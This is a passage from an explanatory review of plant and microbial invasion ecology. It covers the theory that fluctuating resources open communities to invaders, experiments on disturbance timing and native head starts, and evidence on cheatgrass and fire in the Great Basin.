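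Neither diversity nor productivity explained the difference between the regions. Undisturbed plots in Montana had 90% more native species than those in La Pampa, so Montana should have been harder to invade under the old idea that diversity repels invaders. The Montana plots also had 30% less native plant cover, the study's measure of productivity, so Montana should again have been harder to invade if productive places are easier to invade. Available nitrogen matched the results better. Soil nitrate was 120% higher in Montana than in La Pampa, and digging raised it by 180%. Phosphorus and potassium did not show this pattern.

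Native plant cover was the best single predictor of how many newcomers established, with fewer newcomers where cover was higher. Nitrate was the next best, with more newcomers where nitrate was higher. In a joint analysis, species richness made a small contribution, with higher richness predicting more newcomers, where Elton would have expected fewer.

The comparison between regions is limited evidence because it covers only two places. Montana has freezing winters and half as much rain as the other region, and any of the differences between them could have contributed. The relationship with native cover is more convincing because it also held within each region and among both dug and undug plots. Once the analysis accounted for region and digging, nitrate predicted invasion only among dug plots. This may be partly because Pearson and colleagues measured nitrate more coarsely, with one pooled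 soil sample per site and treatment, whereas they estimated cover for every plot.

They also followed some of the unsown plots for four years, to see how quickly the residents recovered and which species replaced them.

| | Montana | La Pampa |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rain and snow | 32 cm | 63 cm |
| Exotic share of plant cover in a wider survey | 27% | 2% |
| Native cover on dug plots | Still reduced after four years | Recovered by the second year |
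| Exotic cover on dug plots | Still raised after four years | No detectable change |

Exotics invaded only the region whose residents recovered slowly. This agrees with the prediction that a community is easier to invade when its residents take longer to recapture resources.

### The unexplained advantage of non-natives

In the unsown Montana plots, digging cut native cover by more than 50% and raised exotic cover by more than 200%. Natives fell from 93% of the vegetation to half. The theory explains why new plants arrived on the dug ground, but not why most of them were exotic, since Davis and colleagues held that exotic invaders and native colonisers get in by the same process.

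Pearson and co-workers looked for the reason among the species that could have arrived. Many annuals are ruderal, meaning that they grow fast, seed early and do well on freshly disturbed ground. In both regions, at least 70% of the exotic species in the plots were annuals, compared with under 40% of the native species. A sudden supply of nitrogen and light favours fast-growing plants of any origin, and most of the fast-growing plants here were exotic.

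The exotic list may include many such plants because the exotics' home regions have more of them, because trade and farming carry ruderal plants more often than others, or because people have bred plants to grow fast. But the makeup of the list cannot be the whole explanation. In Montana, exotic annuals gained more than native annuals even after Pearson and colleagues allowed for the number of species in each group.

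La Pampa had an equally lopsided list, but exotics gained nothing there. Pearson and colleagues attribute this to La Pampa's native perennials, many of which are strong competitors that quickly cover bare ground, whereas those in Montana are adapted to cold and drought and respond slowly to a flush of nutrients. On this account, exotics benefit from disturbance only where fast-growing exotics are present and the resident plants respond slowly. *Why does disturbance commonly favor exotic plants over their native counterparts?* (Journal of Ecology Blog, 2023) gives the same two conditions as the hypothesis behind later digging and sowing experiments.

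A simpler possible explanation is that exotics gained more because more of their seeds arrived. Nobody measured how many seeds of each kind fell naturally on the unsown plots, and the results from the sown plots can't rule this out because the researchers sowed only exotics. Sowing native and exotic annuals in equal numbers on the same dug ground would distinguish between the two explanations.

The theory concerns only how open a place is to invaders, so an advantage from faster growth or more seeds does not contradict it. But Davis and colleagues also relied on the 1995 finding that exotic invaders and native colonisers were functionally indistinguishable, and the Montana species lists do not fit that finding. A companion paper, Pearson, Ortega and colleagues (2018), *Community assembly theory*, proposes using native species as a benchmark. Exotics whose traits suit local conditions in the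 same way as natives' traits do should perform like natives, while those that interact with local conditions in new ways may do much better or much worse.

### Which plants gain from added nutrients and light

Results from other grasslands also suggest that a species' origin matters. The Nutrient Network is a group of researchers who apply the same fertiliser and fencing treatments at grassland sites around the world. In 2015 Seabloom and co-workers reported that adding nutrients at these sites increased the cover and number of exotic species and reduced the cover and diversity of native ones. The plots were fertilised without being dug, so the exotics' advantage cannot have depended on broken ground. Because the sites share a method, the result is also unlikely to reflect the peculiarities of one place, as results from Buxton or a single Californian hillside might.

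Pot experiments have given less consistent results. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Increases in multiple resources promote competitive ability of naturalized non-native plants*, grew 24 grassland species in two experiments, one in China and one in Germany. Plants grew alone, with a neighbour of their own species or with a neighbour of another species, at two levels of fertiliser and two of light. The table shows how much more above-ground biomass non-natives produced than natives, averaged over the three planting arrangements.

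| Treatment | Non-natives' lead in biomass |
|---|---|
| Low nutrients, low light | 48% |
| High nutrients only | 48% |
| High light only | 69% |
| High nutrients and high light | 111% |

The lead was statistically clear only when both resources were raised. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the number of factors that limit growth. When plants get more nitrogen but stay in shade, the lack of light still limits every species. Once both shortages end, a species with some other advantage, such as fewer insects that eat it, can outgrow the others. This would also help explain the effect of disturbance, which often releases nutrients and lets in light at the same time.

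The large number of pots makes the evidence for the role of light look stronger than it is. In the Chinese experiment, all the shaded plants stood in one cage and all the unshaded ones in another, so any other difference between the cages would look like an effect of light. Even when both resources were plentiful, the native plant was larger in 38% of the pairs of competing native and non-native species. The plants also started together as seedlings, so the experiments tested competition from an equal start rather than an invader's ability to enter an established community.

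In *Soil nutrient limitation and natural enemies promote the establishment of alien species*, adding nutrients seemed to favour the native plants, although the aliens also grew more. The researchers planted one alien surrounded by six native species in each of 288 pots and fertilised half of the pots. After ten weeks, fertiliser had made the aliens about 3.6 times as heavy and the native communities about 6.3 times as heavy, so the alien's share of the biomass was 45% with fertiliser and 59% without it.

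The nutrients therefore helped the invader a great deal in terms of its own growth, which is one of the measures that Davis and colleagues proposed, but hurt it in terms of its share of the community. The natives in these pots evidently took up much of the new supply themselves, and under the theory a pulse should help newcomers less when residents respond quickly.

The resident plants also affected the outcome of an experiment with *Chromolaena odorata*, a tropical American shrub that has invaded much of Asia and Africa. *Nutrient fluctuation has different effects on a tropical invader* describes 315 artificial communities, some made of plants from the shrub's native range and others of plants from regions it has invaded. The effect of a fluctuating nutrient supply depended on where the residents came from, and the theory worked best for species-poor communities from the invaded regions.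 Unlike in the German weather experiment, diversity reduced the effect of fluctuation, perhaps because communities with more species were more likely to include one that could take up a nutrient pulse quickly.

Most of these experiments compare more of a resource with less, although the theory is about fluctuation. Lu and colleagues instead varied the timing of nitrogen and kept the total the same. They grew redroot pigweed, an American weed, with soybean in pots and supplied the nitrogen in small regular doses, in one dose at planting, or in two doses, at planting and at flowering. At the first harvest, the pigweed was largest in the pots given one dose, and at the three later harvests it was largest in those given two. Soybean growing beside pigweed did best on the steady supply, by up to 14%. So the timing of nitrogen can favour an invader even when the amount does not change, although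 the effect was modest and the soybean plants still outweighed the pigweed by the end.

An invader might gain from a resource pulse because it grows faster than its neighbours or because the neighbours hinder it less. In *Disturbance, resource pulses and invasion*, Besaw found that exotic annuals were favoured by short-term shifts in competition, not by differences in how much each plant grew in response to the resources. This is close to the theory's assumption that competition eases for a while when resources are unused.

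### From small plots to whole grasslands

Sowing experiments test whether seeds can establish, but not whether they would have arrived on their own. Even plentiful seeds are not always enough. In a thesis on Chilean needle grass, a South American species that invades native grassland in Australia, Faithfull found that intact grassland kept the species out even when many seeds arrived. Seedlings established only where the native grasses had died, in gaps about a metre across but not in gaps of 10 to 30 cm.

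That threshold matters for experiments on small plots, because intact plants around a one-metre clearing can shade its edges and send roots into it, whereas most of the ground inside a large fire has no living plants nearby. Small plots may therefore understate the opening that a large disturbance creates. Faithfull also examined old aerial photographs, which cover far more ground than any plot. Patches of needle grass spread slowly or not at all where they bordered healthy native grassland, and by more than five metres a year where the grassland was in poor condition. This pattern is consistent with the sowing results, although poor grassland may differ from healthy grassland in ways other than its gaps.

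The relationship between diversity and invasion can reverse with scale. Pearson and colleagues note that experiments on plots of about a square metre have found that diversity reduces invasion when other conditions are equal, but surveys of areas above 30 square metres tend to find more invaders in more diverse places, probably because soil and resources vary more over a large area. We therefore can't infer from a strong effect in a plot which of two landscapes has more invaders.

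Short experiments also provide little evidence about whether newcomers last. As a precaution, the researchers in Montana destroyed the sown exotics before they could set seed, so whether the plants would have spread is unknown. *Grassland invasions* reports a follow-up survey at Buxton in 1999, three years after the fertility, disturbance and climate treatments had ended. Tor-grass was still expanding, although Derbyshire is at the northern limit of its range in Britain. None of the other sown species had kept spreading in this way.

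Buried seed could in principle have given the others another chance at the next disturbance. But *Soil seed bank of an upland calcareous grassland after 6 years* reports that, after six years of treatments, most of the seeds in the soil belonged to small-seeded species native to the site. Large-seeded species, native or introduced, were rare or absent. The large-seeded invaders, which had depended least on disturbance to get in, therefore had almost no buried seed from which to return.

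## Experiments on how long a community stays open

Sowing every plot on the same day can show that digging or fertiliser opens a community to newcomers, but not when the community closes again. To find that out, experimenters have to vary the time between the disturbance and the newcomers' arrival. Davis and Pelsor found that a change in resource availability lasting a few weeks affected newcomers, which suggested that openings might be brief.

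According to the theory of fluctuating resources, an opening lasts until the residents have taken up the surplus resources. Its length should therefore depend on the size of the shock and how fast the residents recover. A newcomer that arrives after the opening has closed faces a priority effect, in which the order of arrival influences which species end up dominating.

### Shock size and recovery speed

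Suppose that the residents recapture half of the remaining surplus every h weeks. If a shock leaves a surplus S, and a seedling needs at least m to survive, the length of the invasion window in weeks is

T = h × log₂(S / m)

In the invented cases below, a seedling needs 3 units.

| Surplus after the shock | Time for residents to halve it | Length of the window |
|---|---|---|
| 12 units | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
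| 24 units | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 12 units | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |

Doubling the size of the shock lengthens the window by one halving time, whereas doubling the halving time doubles the window. Size matters more when the shock barely exceeds what a seedling needs. With a halving time of two weeks, a surplus of 4 units gives a window of about six days, and a surplus of 8 gives one of about twenty days. Real residents won't recover as smoothly as they do in the formula.

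### Zooplankton in a subarctic pond

Symons and Arnott (2014), in *Timing is everything*, measured an opening of this kind in zooplankton, small drifting aquatic animals, many of which graze on algae. They hung 48 clear plastic 157-litre enclosures in a shallow pond near Churchill in northern Canada, filled them with filtered pond water, and added the pond's own zooplankton at their natural density.

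On one day in June 2011, Symons and Arnott added nutrients to a quarter of the enclosures, salt to another quarter and both to another, leaving the last quarter as controls. The nutrients, nitrogen and phosphorus, feed algae and so increase the zooplankton's food supply. The salt was concentrated enough to kill many individuals of some local species, which reduces how much food the residents eat. Both changes lasted because the salt stayed in the water and they topped up the nutrients every nine days.

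The newcomers came from about 50 pools and ponds within 4 km. Symons and Arnott mixed the catch and added it to each enclosure once, 5, 14 or 23 days after the change. Each batch contained an average of 11 species that the pond lacked. Twenty-eight days after adding a batch, they measured what share of the animals in the enclosure belonged to these species.

| Enclosures | Newcomers added on day 5 | Added on day 14 | Added on day 23 |
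|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Little success | Little success | Little success |
| Nutrients | More than control | Same as control | Same as control |
| Salt | More than control | More than control | Same as control |
| Nutrients and salt | Most success | More than control | Same as control |

The opening that nutrients created closed between day 5 and day 14, and the one that salt created closed between day 14 and day 23. The extra nutrients and the salt were still present then, but the residents had changed. In the fertilised enclosures a large water flea, *Daphnia tenebrosa*, had multiplied and become dominant. The salted enclosures had fewer survivors, and many were copepods, which have longer life cycles than water fleas. Salt also tends to slow reproduction. Symons and Arnott had predicted that killing residents would leave a community open longer than feeding them.

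They then checked which conditions on the day of arrival predicted success. Newcomers did better where there were fewer residents (p = 0.03) and, a little less clearly, where there was more chlorophyll (p = 0.06), which served as a measure of algae and therefore of food. Neither the diversity of the residents (p = 0.48) nor their number of species (p = 0.92) predicted success.

The chlorophyll result does not fit the theory well. Symons and Arnott treat chlorophyll as a measure of supply, but it comes from algae that nothing has eaten yet, so it is closer to a measure of the surplus. On day 14 the fertilised enclosures still had plenty of chlorophyll but were no easier to invade than the controls, so having food in the water when the newcomers arrived was not enough to keep the community open. The growing *Daphnia* population may have eaten the algae before the newcomers could multiply, or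 the newcomers may have been too outnumbered.

The batches averaged 79 animals on day 5, 58 on day 14 and 71 on day 23. These differences are too small to explain why success had fallen to the control level by day 23. The season is harder to rule out because every enclosure changed on the same day in June, so later batches also arrived later in the summer, in cooler water. So few newcomers succeeded in the controls at any date that the controls cannot show whether the season alone would have reduced success. But the season cannot explain why the salted enclosures were still open on day 14 when the fertilised ones had closed.

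Seven of the 13 new species established in at least one enclosure, and six of those seven were water fleas and their relatives, which reproduce without mating. Four of the six species that did not establish in any enclosure were copepods that need a mate to reproduce. A short opening may therefore suit species that can build a population from very few individuals.

The enclosures had natural light, weather and local species, which made them more realistic than laboratory jars. However, a real pond receives newcomers repeatedly, so some would probably arrive while it was open. The experiment measured how much a single newcomer is disadvantaged by arriving late, so it overstates how well a short opening protects a pond with frequent arrivals.

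### Pulses and shocks in jars

Stevens and Li (2011), in *Fluctuating resource availability increases invasibility in microbial microcosms*, studied brief pulses of resources rather than lasting changes. In jars of protists, which are mostly single-celled organisms, they controlled the total amount of nutrients and the number of invaders, and varied the timing of the pulse relative to the invaders' arrival.

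A companion paper, Li and Stevens (2017), *Community temporal variability increases with fluctuating resource availability*, gives the details. Ten resident species, five green algae and five protozoa, had two weeks to settle before four new species arrived. Some jars received all their extra nutrients over two days, which raised the resource concentration by nearly 130%. This pulse came before, with or after the invaders. Other jars received the same total in small daily doses over 42 days, and the controls received no extra nutrients.

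Invaders did well when the pulse coincided with their arrival. But some gained no more from a large pulse than from a continuous supply, perhaps because a slow-growing species can't use much of a two-day pulse. The claim that fluctuation helps invaders therefore needs to account for how fast the invader can respond.

Large pulses of food also made the residents' numbers vary more over time than daily doses did. This effect was about the same whether the pulse came early, on time or late, so the food itself, rather than this variation, probably explains why a well-timed pulse helped invaders.

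An invader can also arrive before a disturbance. In *Disturbances can facilitate prior invasions more than subsequent invasions in microbial communities* (2024), Lear, Hesse and Buckling introduced an invader to a mixture of five bacterial species at eight different times, four before a disturbance and four after. The invader did best when introduced immediately after the disturbance, but had almost no success at the three later times. It did significantly better when introduced at the three earliest times, well before the disturbance, than at those three latest times. These findings held across a range of propagule pressures.

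A newcomer that is already present, even in small numbers, can use freed resources as soon as they appear. In a meadow, this might be a few thistles that were struggling in the shade before a fire. The newcomer must still survive the disturbance, so its advantage presumably shrinks when the disturbance kills newcomers as readily as residents. Experiments that introduce newcomers only after the disturbance leave out this group.

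In other bacterial communities, timing mattered less consistently. For *Impact of timing on the invasion of synthetic bacterial communities* (2024), Dooley, Henry and Bergelson assembled 15 communities, each with 8 to 48 strains from plant leaves. They added one of three invaders at the start, after 24 hours or after seven days. Each day they moved 1% of the culture into fresh medium, so every community lost most of its cells and received new food.

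About 24% of the invasions succeeded. Timing clearly affected success for only one invader, *Pseudomonas poae*, which did best when added at 24 hours and worst when added at the start. The residents' head start therefore can't be all that mattered, because they had none when the invader did worst. Dooley and colleagues suggest that an invader present at the start met every strain, including some that could exclude it. By 24 hours, many strains had died out, and those that remained did not yet use the food as fully as they would later.

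Dooley and colleagues measured the leftover resources by filtering the residents out of the used medium and growing each invader in what remained. The better *P. poae* grew there, the more likely it was to invade the community that had used the medium. This supports the view that unused resources keep a community open. Unlike in the pond, the number of resident species also mattered, with each additional species lowering the chance of a successful invasion by about 3.5 percentage points.

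Invaders could cause damage even when they did not last. In half of the invasions that eventually failed, the community lost at least one resident strain. A survey that counted only lasting invaders would have missed these losses.

### Head starts for native plants

An experimenter can plant residents before the invader instead of waiting for them to recover from a shock. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Growth and Competition of the Tropical Invader Chromolaena odorata*, did this in a garden in southern China with the same American shrub from the fluctuating-nutrient experiment. They planted 90 one-square-metre plots with 36 seedlings each, a mix of the shrub and seven native species. They planted the shrub 21 days before the natives, on the same day, or 21 days after them. Half the plots then received nitrogen in three doses.

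The table shows how much biomass the shrub lost by arriving late instead of on the same day as the natives.

| Shrub's share of the seedlings | Loss without nitrogen | Loss with nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 75% | 55% |
| 42% | 88% | 74% |
| 22% | 86% | 69% |

A three-week delay prevented most of the shrub's growth, and adding nitrogen made up for part of the loss. In the plots with the largest and the smallest share of shrub seedlings, late shrubs given nitrogen did not differ significantly in biomass from shrubs that arrived on time and received none. So a new supply of resources may partly reopen a community after its residents have established.

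Arriving early helped the shrub in a different way. It usually grew no larger than when it arrived with the natives, but it made up a larger share of the plot's biomass because the natives grew less. However, in plots where the shrub was scarce and received no nitrogen, early shrubs produced almost four times as much biomass as shrubs planted on the same day as the natives.

The percentages make nitrogen's special benefit to latecomers look more certain than it is. In the statistical analysis, nitrogen's effect on the shrub's share of the biomass clearly depended on arrival order, but its effect on the shrub's own biomass did not clearly do so. Wei and colleagues also began adding nitrogen 19 days after planting the late shrubs but about 40 days after planting the others, so the late shrubs received it at a younger age. Because they planted seedlings, watered them for two weeks and replaced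 those that died early on, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a late seed would have survived germination in the shade of established plants.

Halassy, Batáry and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analysis identifies native priority as a mechanism*, pooled experiments that gave native plants a head start. They were interested in restoring damaged land, where people can sow natives before weeds arrive, as managers sometimes do after a fire. They compared invaders that arrived after the natives with invaders that arrived at the same time, and took the logarithm of the ratio between the two results to put experiments with different measures on one scale. For example, an invader that arrives after the natives and reaches 40% of the biomass it would have reached if it had arrived with them scores ln 0.4, or about −0.92.

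Giving native plants a head start reduced invaders' performance by more than 60% across 29 data points from 11 publications. Sowing natives more densely did not suppress invaders significantly more, and choosing natives that resembled the invader did not help either. In these experiments, giving natives a head start seems to have mattered more than sowing more of them.

The reduction was not statistically significant among field experiments alone, or among experiments that lasted more than six months. This is a serious gap, because a restored grassland has to resist weeds outdoors for years. Head starts may still work outdoors, since small groups of experiments often give unclear results, and the effect did not differ significantly between field, outdoor-container and greenhouse experiments (p = 0.88). The difference between short and long experiments fell just short of significance (p =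 0.056), so the advantage may well fade with time. Fewer than three data points came from experiments longer than a year.

Halassy and colleagues also cite earlier reviews in which invasive species gained more than natives from arriving early and lost less from arriving late. If that is generally true, a fast-growing exotic species could still establish in a community where most new native species no longer can.

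### From pots and jars to grassland

Experiments in pots and jars are good for testing whether timing matters, because the experimenter decides when everything arrives, but they cannot show how many days a grassland stays open. Bacteria can pass through many generations in a week, while the native grasses on the dug plots in Montana had still not recovered after four years. If a result from a jar applies to a meadow at all, the length of the opening has to be measured relative to the residents' recovery time.

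Sterilising the soil in a pot experiment can reverse its result. In *Soil microbes mediate the effects of resource variability on plant invasion*, Zhang, van Kleunen and colleagues grew eight non-native species among five artificial native communities, varying the amount of nutrients, whether the supply fluctuated, and whether the soil contained living microbes. An earlier version of the paper, *Soil microbes mediate the effects of environmental variability on plant invasion*, reports that in sterilised soil, fluctuation helped the non-natives when nutrients were scarce and had little effect when they were plentiful. In living soil the pattern was the opposite. An experiment that used only sterilised soil could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about a real field.

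Field evidence on the length of fluctuations is scarcer. Koerner, Avolio and colleagues (2015) studied grassland with a moderate supply of moisture, and their paper's title states their conclusion: *Invasibility of a mesic grassland depends on the time-scale of fluctuating resources*. One reason to expect this comes from Schoolmaster and Snyder's model, in which whether fluctuation helped a newcomer depended on how fast conditions changed relative to the residents' turnover. A brief pulse of resources may end before slow residents respond, whereas a supply that stays high for years gives them time to do so.

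The best field evidence on recovery speed comes from a later digging and sowing experiment that Dean Pearson describes for the Journal of Ecology Blog. Pearson and co-workers sowed each of 34 species at the same density in Montana and La Pampa, the two regions studied earlier, and in Turkey, where the species are native. Digging greatly increased the sown species' success in all three regions, but they again did much better in Montana, where the native plants grow slowly, than in La Pampa. Pearson concludes that the speed and extent of the natives' recovery strongly influenced how well the invaders did.

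The experiment also helps explain why so many exotics can exploit a short opening. The flora of Turkey, where the exotics came from, had a much higher proportion of fast-growing ruderal species than the native floras of Montana and La Pampa. The proportion was higher still among the exotics that had reached those two regions, so introduction seems to have favoured these species further.

However, this experiment did not deliberately vary how fast the native plants recovered, and Montana and La Pampa also differ in climate and soil. A more direct test would be to dig plots within one region, keep clipping the native regrowth in half of them, and sow the same newcomers at intervals over several years.

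## Evidence from burned and grazed land

Wildfires and cattle disturb far more land than experiments do, but researchers don't assign them at random, so their effects are harder to separate from those of climate or seed supply. Cheatgrass (*Bromus tectorum*), a much-studied example, is an annual grass that reached the western United States with settlers in the 1800s. It has spread through dry country where sagebrush shrubs grow among tufted perennial bunchgrasses, much of it in the Great Basin, which covers most of Nevada and parts of the surrounding states. Cheatgrass uses the resources that a fire frees, and its dead stems then help the next fire spread.

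### From one fire to the next

Before cheatgrass arrived, bare soil between many of the plants could stop a fire. *Fire needs annual grasses more than annual grasses need fire* (Smith, Allred and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that fires came roughly every 171 to 342 years in the driest type of sagebrush country.

A fire kills the sagebrush and some of the bunchgrasses, leaving surplus water and nitrogen in the soil. The sagebrush may take many decades to return. Cheatgrass produces large amounts of seed and grows in early spring, before most native plants, so it uses much of the surplus before later native seedlings can.

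Cheatgrass is dead and dry by summer. As Ouellet (2026) explains in *How cheatgrass makes more frequent fires more likely*, it fills the gaps between sagebrush plants and leaves fuel there all summer. A fire that would once have gone out on the bare soil in those gaps can now cross them. That fire kills any young sagebrush, and cheatgrass comes back within a few years.

Chambers and co-workers (2007) tested the first half of this sequence experimentally. *Prefire grazing by cattle increases postfire resistance to exotic annual grass* (Davies, Bates and colleagues, 2016) summarises their results. (Kirk Davies, a rangeland scientist in Oregon, is not the Davis who proposed the fluctuating-resources theory.) Either burning plots or removing their perennial grasses and herbs increased cheatgrass's biomass and seed production two- to sixfold, and doing both increased them 10- to 30-fold. This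 is close to the 4- to 36-fold increase expected if the two effects simply multiplied. As at Buxton, the combination had the largest effect. Bunchgrasses that survive a fire therefore do a great deal to keep cheatgrass out.

D'Antonio and Vitousek (1992), in *Biological Invasions by Exotic Grasses, the Grass/Fire Cycle, and Global Change*, named this feedback the grass-fire cycle. An invading grass makes fires more frequent or more intense, and the fires help the grass spread. Mack and D'Antonio (1998) identified 14 cases in which invading grasses had increased fire. In at least two of them, the cycle began without any initial disturbance.

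Here the invader helps cause the next disturbance, which changes the conditions under which it can persist. The invented newcomer described earlier persisted with a fire every five years and disappeared with one every ten. If fires came every ten years while it was scarce, but every five once it was common enough to carry them, it would die out if it started out scarce but persist if it started out common. A single lucky opening that made it common enough to carry fire could therefore have permanent effects.

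### Fire records and satellite maps

In *Introduced annual grass increases regional fire activity across the arid western USA* (2013), Balch, Bradley and colleagues tested whether cheatgrass increases fire across the Great Basin by comparing land-cover maps with satellite records of burned ground and a government registry of fires. In *Cheatgrass (Bromus tectorum) distribution in the intermountain Western United States* (2017), Bradley, Curtis and colleagues repeated the comparison over a larger area with a newer map.

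| Comparison | Share of cheatgrass land that burned | Share of other land that burned |
|---|---|---|
| Balch and colleagues, 1990s | 16% | 1–5%, depending on native vegetation type |
| Balch and colleagues, 2000–2009 | 13% | 0.5–6%, depending on vegetation type |
| Bradley and colleagues, satellite map, 2000–2014 | 10.7% | 5.2% |
| Bradley and colleagues, field records, 2000–2014 | 13.6% | 4.9% |

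If 13% of an area burns in ten years, a given spot burns about once in 78 years. For land under other plants, such as sagebrush, the interval was 196 years, according to *Tracking invasive cheatgrass role in larger, more frequent Western fires* (2012). Sagebrush recovers slowly. Suppose it needs 50 years without fire, and the chance of fire is the same every year. It would get those 50 years about 77% of the time at the 196-year interval and 52% of the time at the 78-year interval.

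Bradley and colleagues mapped cheatgrass using 11,307 field records and satellite measurements of greenness. Cheatgrass turns green earlier than the native plants and grows much more in wet years than in dry ones, which helps distinguish it in satellite data. They estimated that it covers at least 15% of the ground across 210,000 km², nearly a third of the region. Their figures imply an average interval between fires of about 140 years on cheatgrass land and 290 on the rest, so cheatgrass land again burned about twice as often. But the interval depends heavily on which land is included. The newer map includes eastern Washington, for example, which has abundant cheatgrass and few large fires.

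The map classified 74% of test points correctly. Its errors mix the two kinds of land, which tends to hide a real difference between them, and the field records do show a wider contrast. In those records, fire was much more common where cheatgrass covered more than about 1% of the ground, but it did not clearly increase further at higher cover. However, cheatgrass varies so much from year to year that some plots with low cover in a dry year probably had far more in a wet one.

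A bigger problem is that fires may let cheatgrass in, which would produce the same association even if cheatgrass had no effect on fire. Bradley and colleagues mapped cheatgrass and counted fires over nearly the same years, so ground that burned in 2002 and filled with cheatgrass by 2006 would count as cheatgrass land that had burned. Balch and colleagues' comparison for 2000–2009 is more convincing because their cheatgrass map came from 1990s satellite data, which predates the fires. Their comparison for the 1990s lacks this separation in time, which may be one reason it shows a larger difference.

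In *Invasive grasses increase fire occurrence and frequency across US ecoregions*, Fusco, Finn and colleagues (2019) looked beyond cheatgrass to 12 invasive grasses, in habitats from Florida pine savannah to south-western desert. They divided the land into squares 500 metres wide and used fire records from 2000 to 2015 to compare invaded squares with uninvaded ones within 5 km. For eight of the grasses, invaded squares were 27% to 230% more likely to have burned. For the six species with enough repeated fires to test, fires were also 24% to 150% more frequent.

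These differences remained after Fusco and colleagues accounted for roads, development, region and the expected natural vegetation. But whether a square was invaded explained at most 5.9% of the variation in fire, and only about 0.6% for cheatgrass. Such low figures are expected, because chance largely decides whether a particular square burns within 16 years. Still, they mean that the presence of an invasive grass is a poor guide to where the next fire will be.

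The evidence that these grasses make fires larger is weaker. Fires on cheatgrass squares were smaller on average than fires nearby, and invasion did not predict fire size for any species once the other factors were included. Yet UC Santa Barbara's *Invasive Grass Fuels Fire Activity in the West* reports that cheatgrass played a part in 39 of the 50 largest Great Basin fires of the 2000s. Both could be true if crews quickly put out many small cheatgrass fires near towns while a few remote ones grow very large.

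Plants other than cheatgrass also provide fine fuel. Pilliod, Welty and Arkle (2017), in *Refining the cheatgrass–fire cycle in the Great Basin*, modelled 26 years of weather and plant cover. Cheatgrass increased in wet years, especially if one of the previous three years had also been wet. But the area burned in a given year depended mostly on native herbs and non-native broad-leaved plants, and cheatgrass contributed mainly through dead material from earlier years. A wet year can therefore increase cheatgrass immediately and fuel a fire later, so researchers surveying the land might attribute to the fire an increase that began with the rain.

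### Invasion without fire

Smith and colleagues asked how often annual grasses take over without fire. They used yearly satellite maps of the Great Basin to find ground that changed from shrubs or perennial grasses to mostly annual plants between 1994 and 2020. Field surveys of 2,632 such places confirmed that introduced annual grasses were usually the most abundant plants. The researchers attributed a change to fire if the ground had burned in the previous ten years, because annual grasses respond most strongly within about five years of a fire.

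About 87,600 km² changed at least once, and 78% of it had not burned in the preceding decade. Of the unburned area, 62.5% changed back at least once, compared with 41.4% of the burned area, but unburned land still made up 77% of the net expansion. Annual grasses also persisted without fire. Of the land that they dominated in the early 1990s and that never burned afterwards, more than 91% was still under annual grass near the end of the period.

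This is strong evidence that cheatgrass can take over without fire. It is still consistent with fire having a large effect, because little of the region burns in any given decade, roughly 5% as Bradley and colleagues' figures suggest. If that 5% accounted for 22% of the changes, burned land was about five times as likely to change as unburned land.

Fire may not have caused all of that difference. Before the fires, annual plants covered an average of 12.3% of the places that later changed and 6.6% of the burned places that did not. Smith and colleagues conclude that fire often speeds up a takeover that is already under way. The bacterial experiment is consistent with this conclusion, since an invader did well there if it was present before a disturbance.

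In *Disentangling drivers of annual grass invasion* (2024), Urza, Board and colleagues modelled 37,219 unburned and 6,340 burned field plots to predict where cheatgrass would make up more than 15% of the plant cover, given the climate and soil moisture. Burning raised the probability by a median of 14%, but across the whole sagebrush region, climate and soil mattered more than fire.

| Type of land | Share of the sagebrush region |
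|---|---|
| Resistant to cheatgrass dominance even if it burns | 55% |
| At risk of cheatgrass dominance because of fire | 10–31%, depending on the threshold |
| Susceptible even without fire | 5% |

The last figure looks hard to reconcile with the large unburned area that Smith and colleagues found. This may partly be because Smith and colleagues counted all annual grasses in the Great Basin, whereas Urza and colleagues studied only cheatgrass across a wider and often cooler region. The models also did not include how much cheatgrass a plot contained before it burned. Invaded land burns more often, so the 14% may partly reflect cheatgrass that was already there.

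Takeover without fire is stronger evidence against a simple disturbance hypothesis than against the theory of fluctuating resources, because a wet year, like a fire, can leave water unused. But in two of the examples that Smith and colleagues plotted, annual plants increased steadily over many years while shrubs gradually declined. This looks more like a slow build-up of seed, or competition that favored the annual grasses, than one brief opening.

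### Roads, climate and old overgrazing

Cheatgrass is more common near roads, railways and power lines, which can spread its seed and disturb the soil. Fires started by people are also strongly associated with these features. People ignited 74.5% of the recorded fires on cheatgrass land, compared with 27.1% elsewhere, and 88% of the fires started by fireworks were on cheatgrass land.

Fusco and colleagues accounted for the distance to the nearest road, but neither they nor the other mapping teams measured how many seeds arrived. The example of the thistles by the road has the same problem, over a much smaller area.

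Climate also affects both fire and cheatgrass. *Drivers of Bromus tectorum Abundance in the Western North American Sagebrush Steppe* describes a survey of 555 sites in which cheatgrass took over mainly where summers were dry and native grasses sparse. Dry summers also favour fire. Comparing squares within 5 km of each other removes much of the difference in climate, but not all of it, because a hot south-facing slope may be only a few hundred metres from a cool north-facing one.

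After European-American settlement, sheep, cattle and horses severely overgrazed much of the sagebrush country and reduced its perennial grasses. Satellite fire records, which begin in 1984, cannot show where this damage was worst. Some of the land that changed without fire may therefore have lost its bunchgrasses a century earlier, in which case the absence of fire would be a poor indicator that land was undisturbed.

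*Research gaps limit understanding of invasion‑fire cycles* (2025) still calls for work on how seed supply, ignitions, climate and resource availability affect these cycles. It also describes their importance in driving plant invasions as unsettled.

### Gaps between bunchgrasses

Cattle could open sagebrush country to cheatgrass by eating and trampling the bunchgrasses. In *Conditions favouring Bromus tectorum dominance of endangered sagebrush steppe ecosystems*, Reisner, Grace and colleagues (2013) examined this at 75 sites. Heavier grazing was associated with less bunchgrass cover and with wider, better-connected gaps between the plants, and larger gaps were associated with more cheatgrass.

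This fits the theory well, because bunchgrasses use much the same water and nutrients as cheatgrass, at much the same times. The plants' arrangement matters as well as their total cover, as it did for the needle grass that established only in large gaps. Reisner and colleagues recommended keeping bunchgrasses dense and well dispersed and maintaining the living soil crust, which makes it harder for cheatgrass to establish. They suggested that reducing cumulative cattle grazing might be one of the most effective ways to do this.

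Their study compared existing sites, so the heavily grazed ones may have differed in other ways. Davies and colleagues also object that it did not account for fire, and that the harm it found probably came from sustained overgrazing. Both objections limit how far the results apply to moderate grazing, but neither is a reason to doubt that heavy grazing opens gaps.

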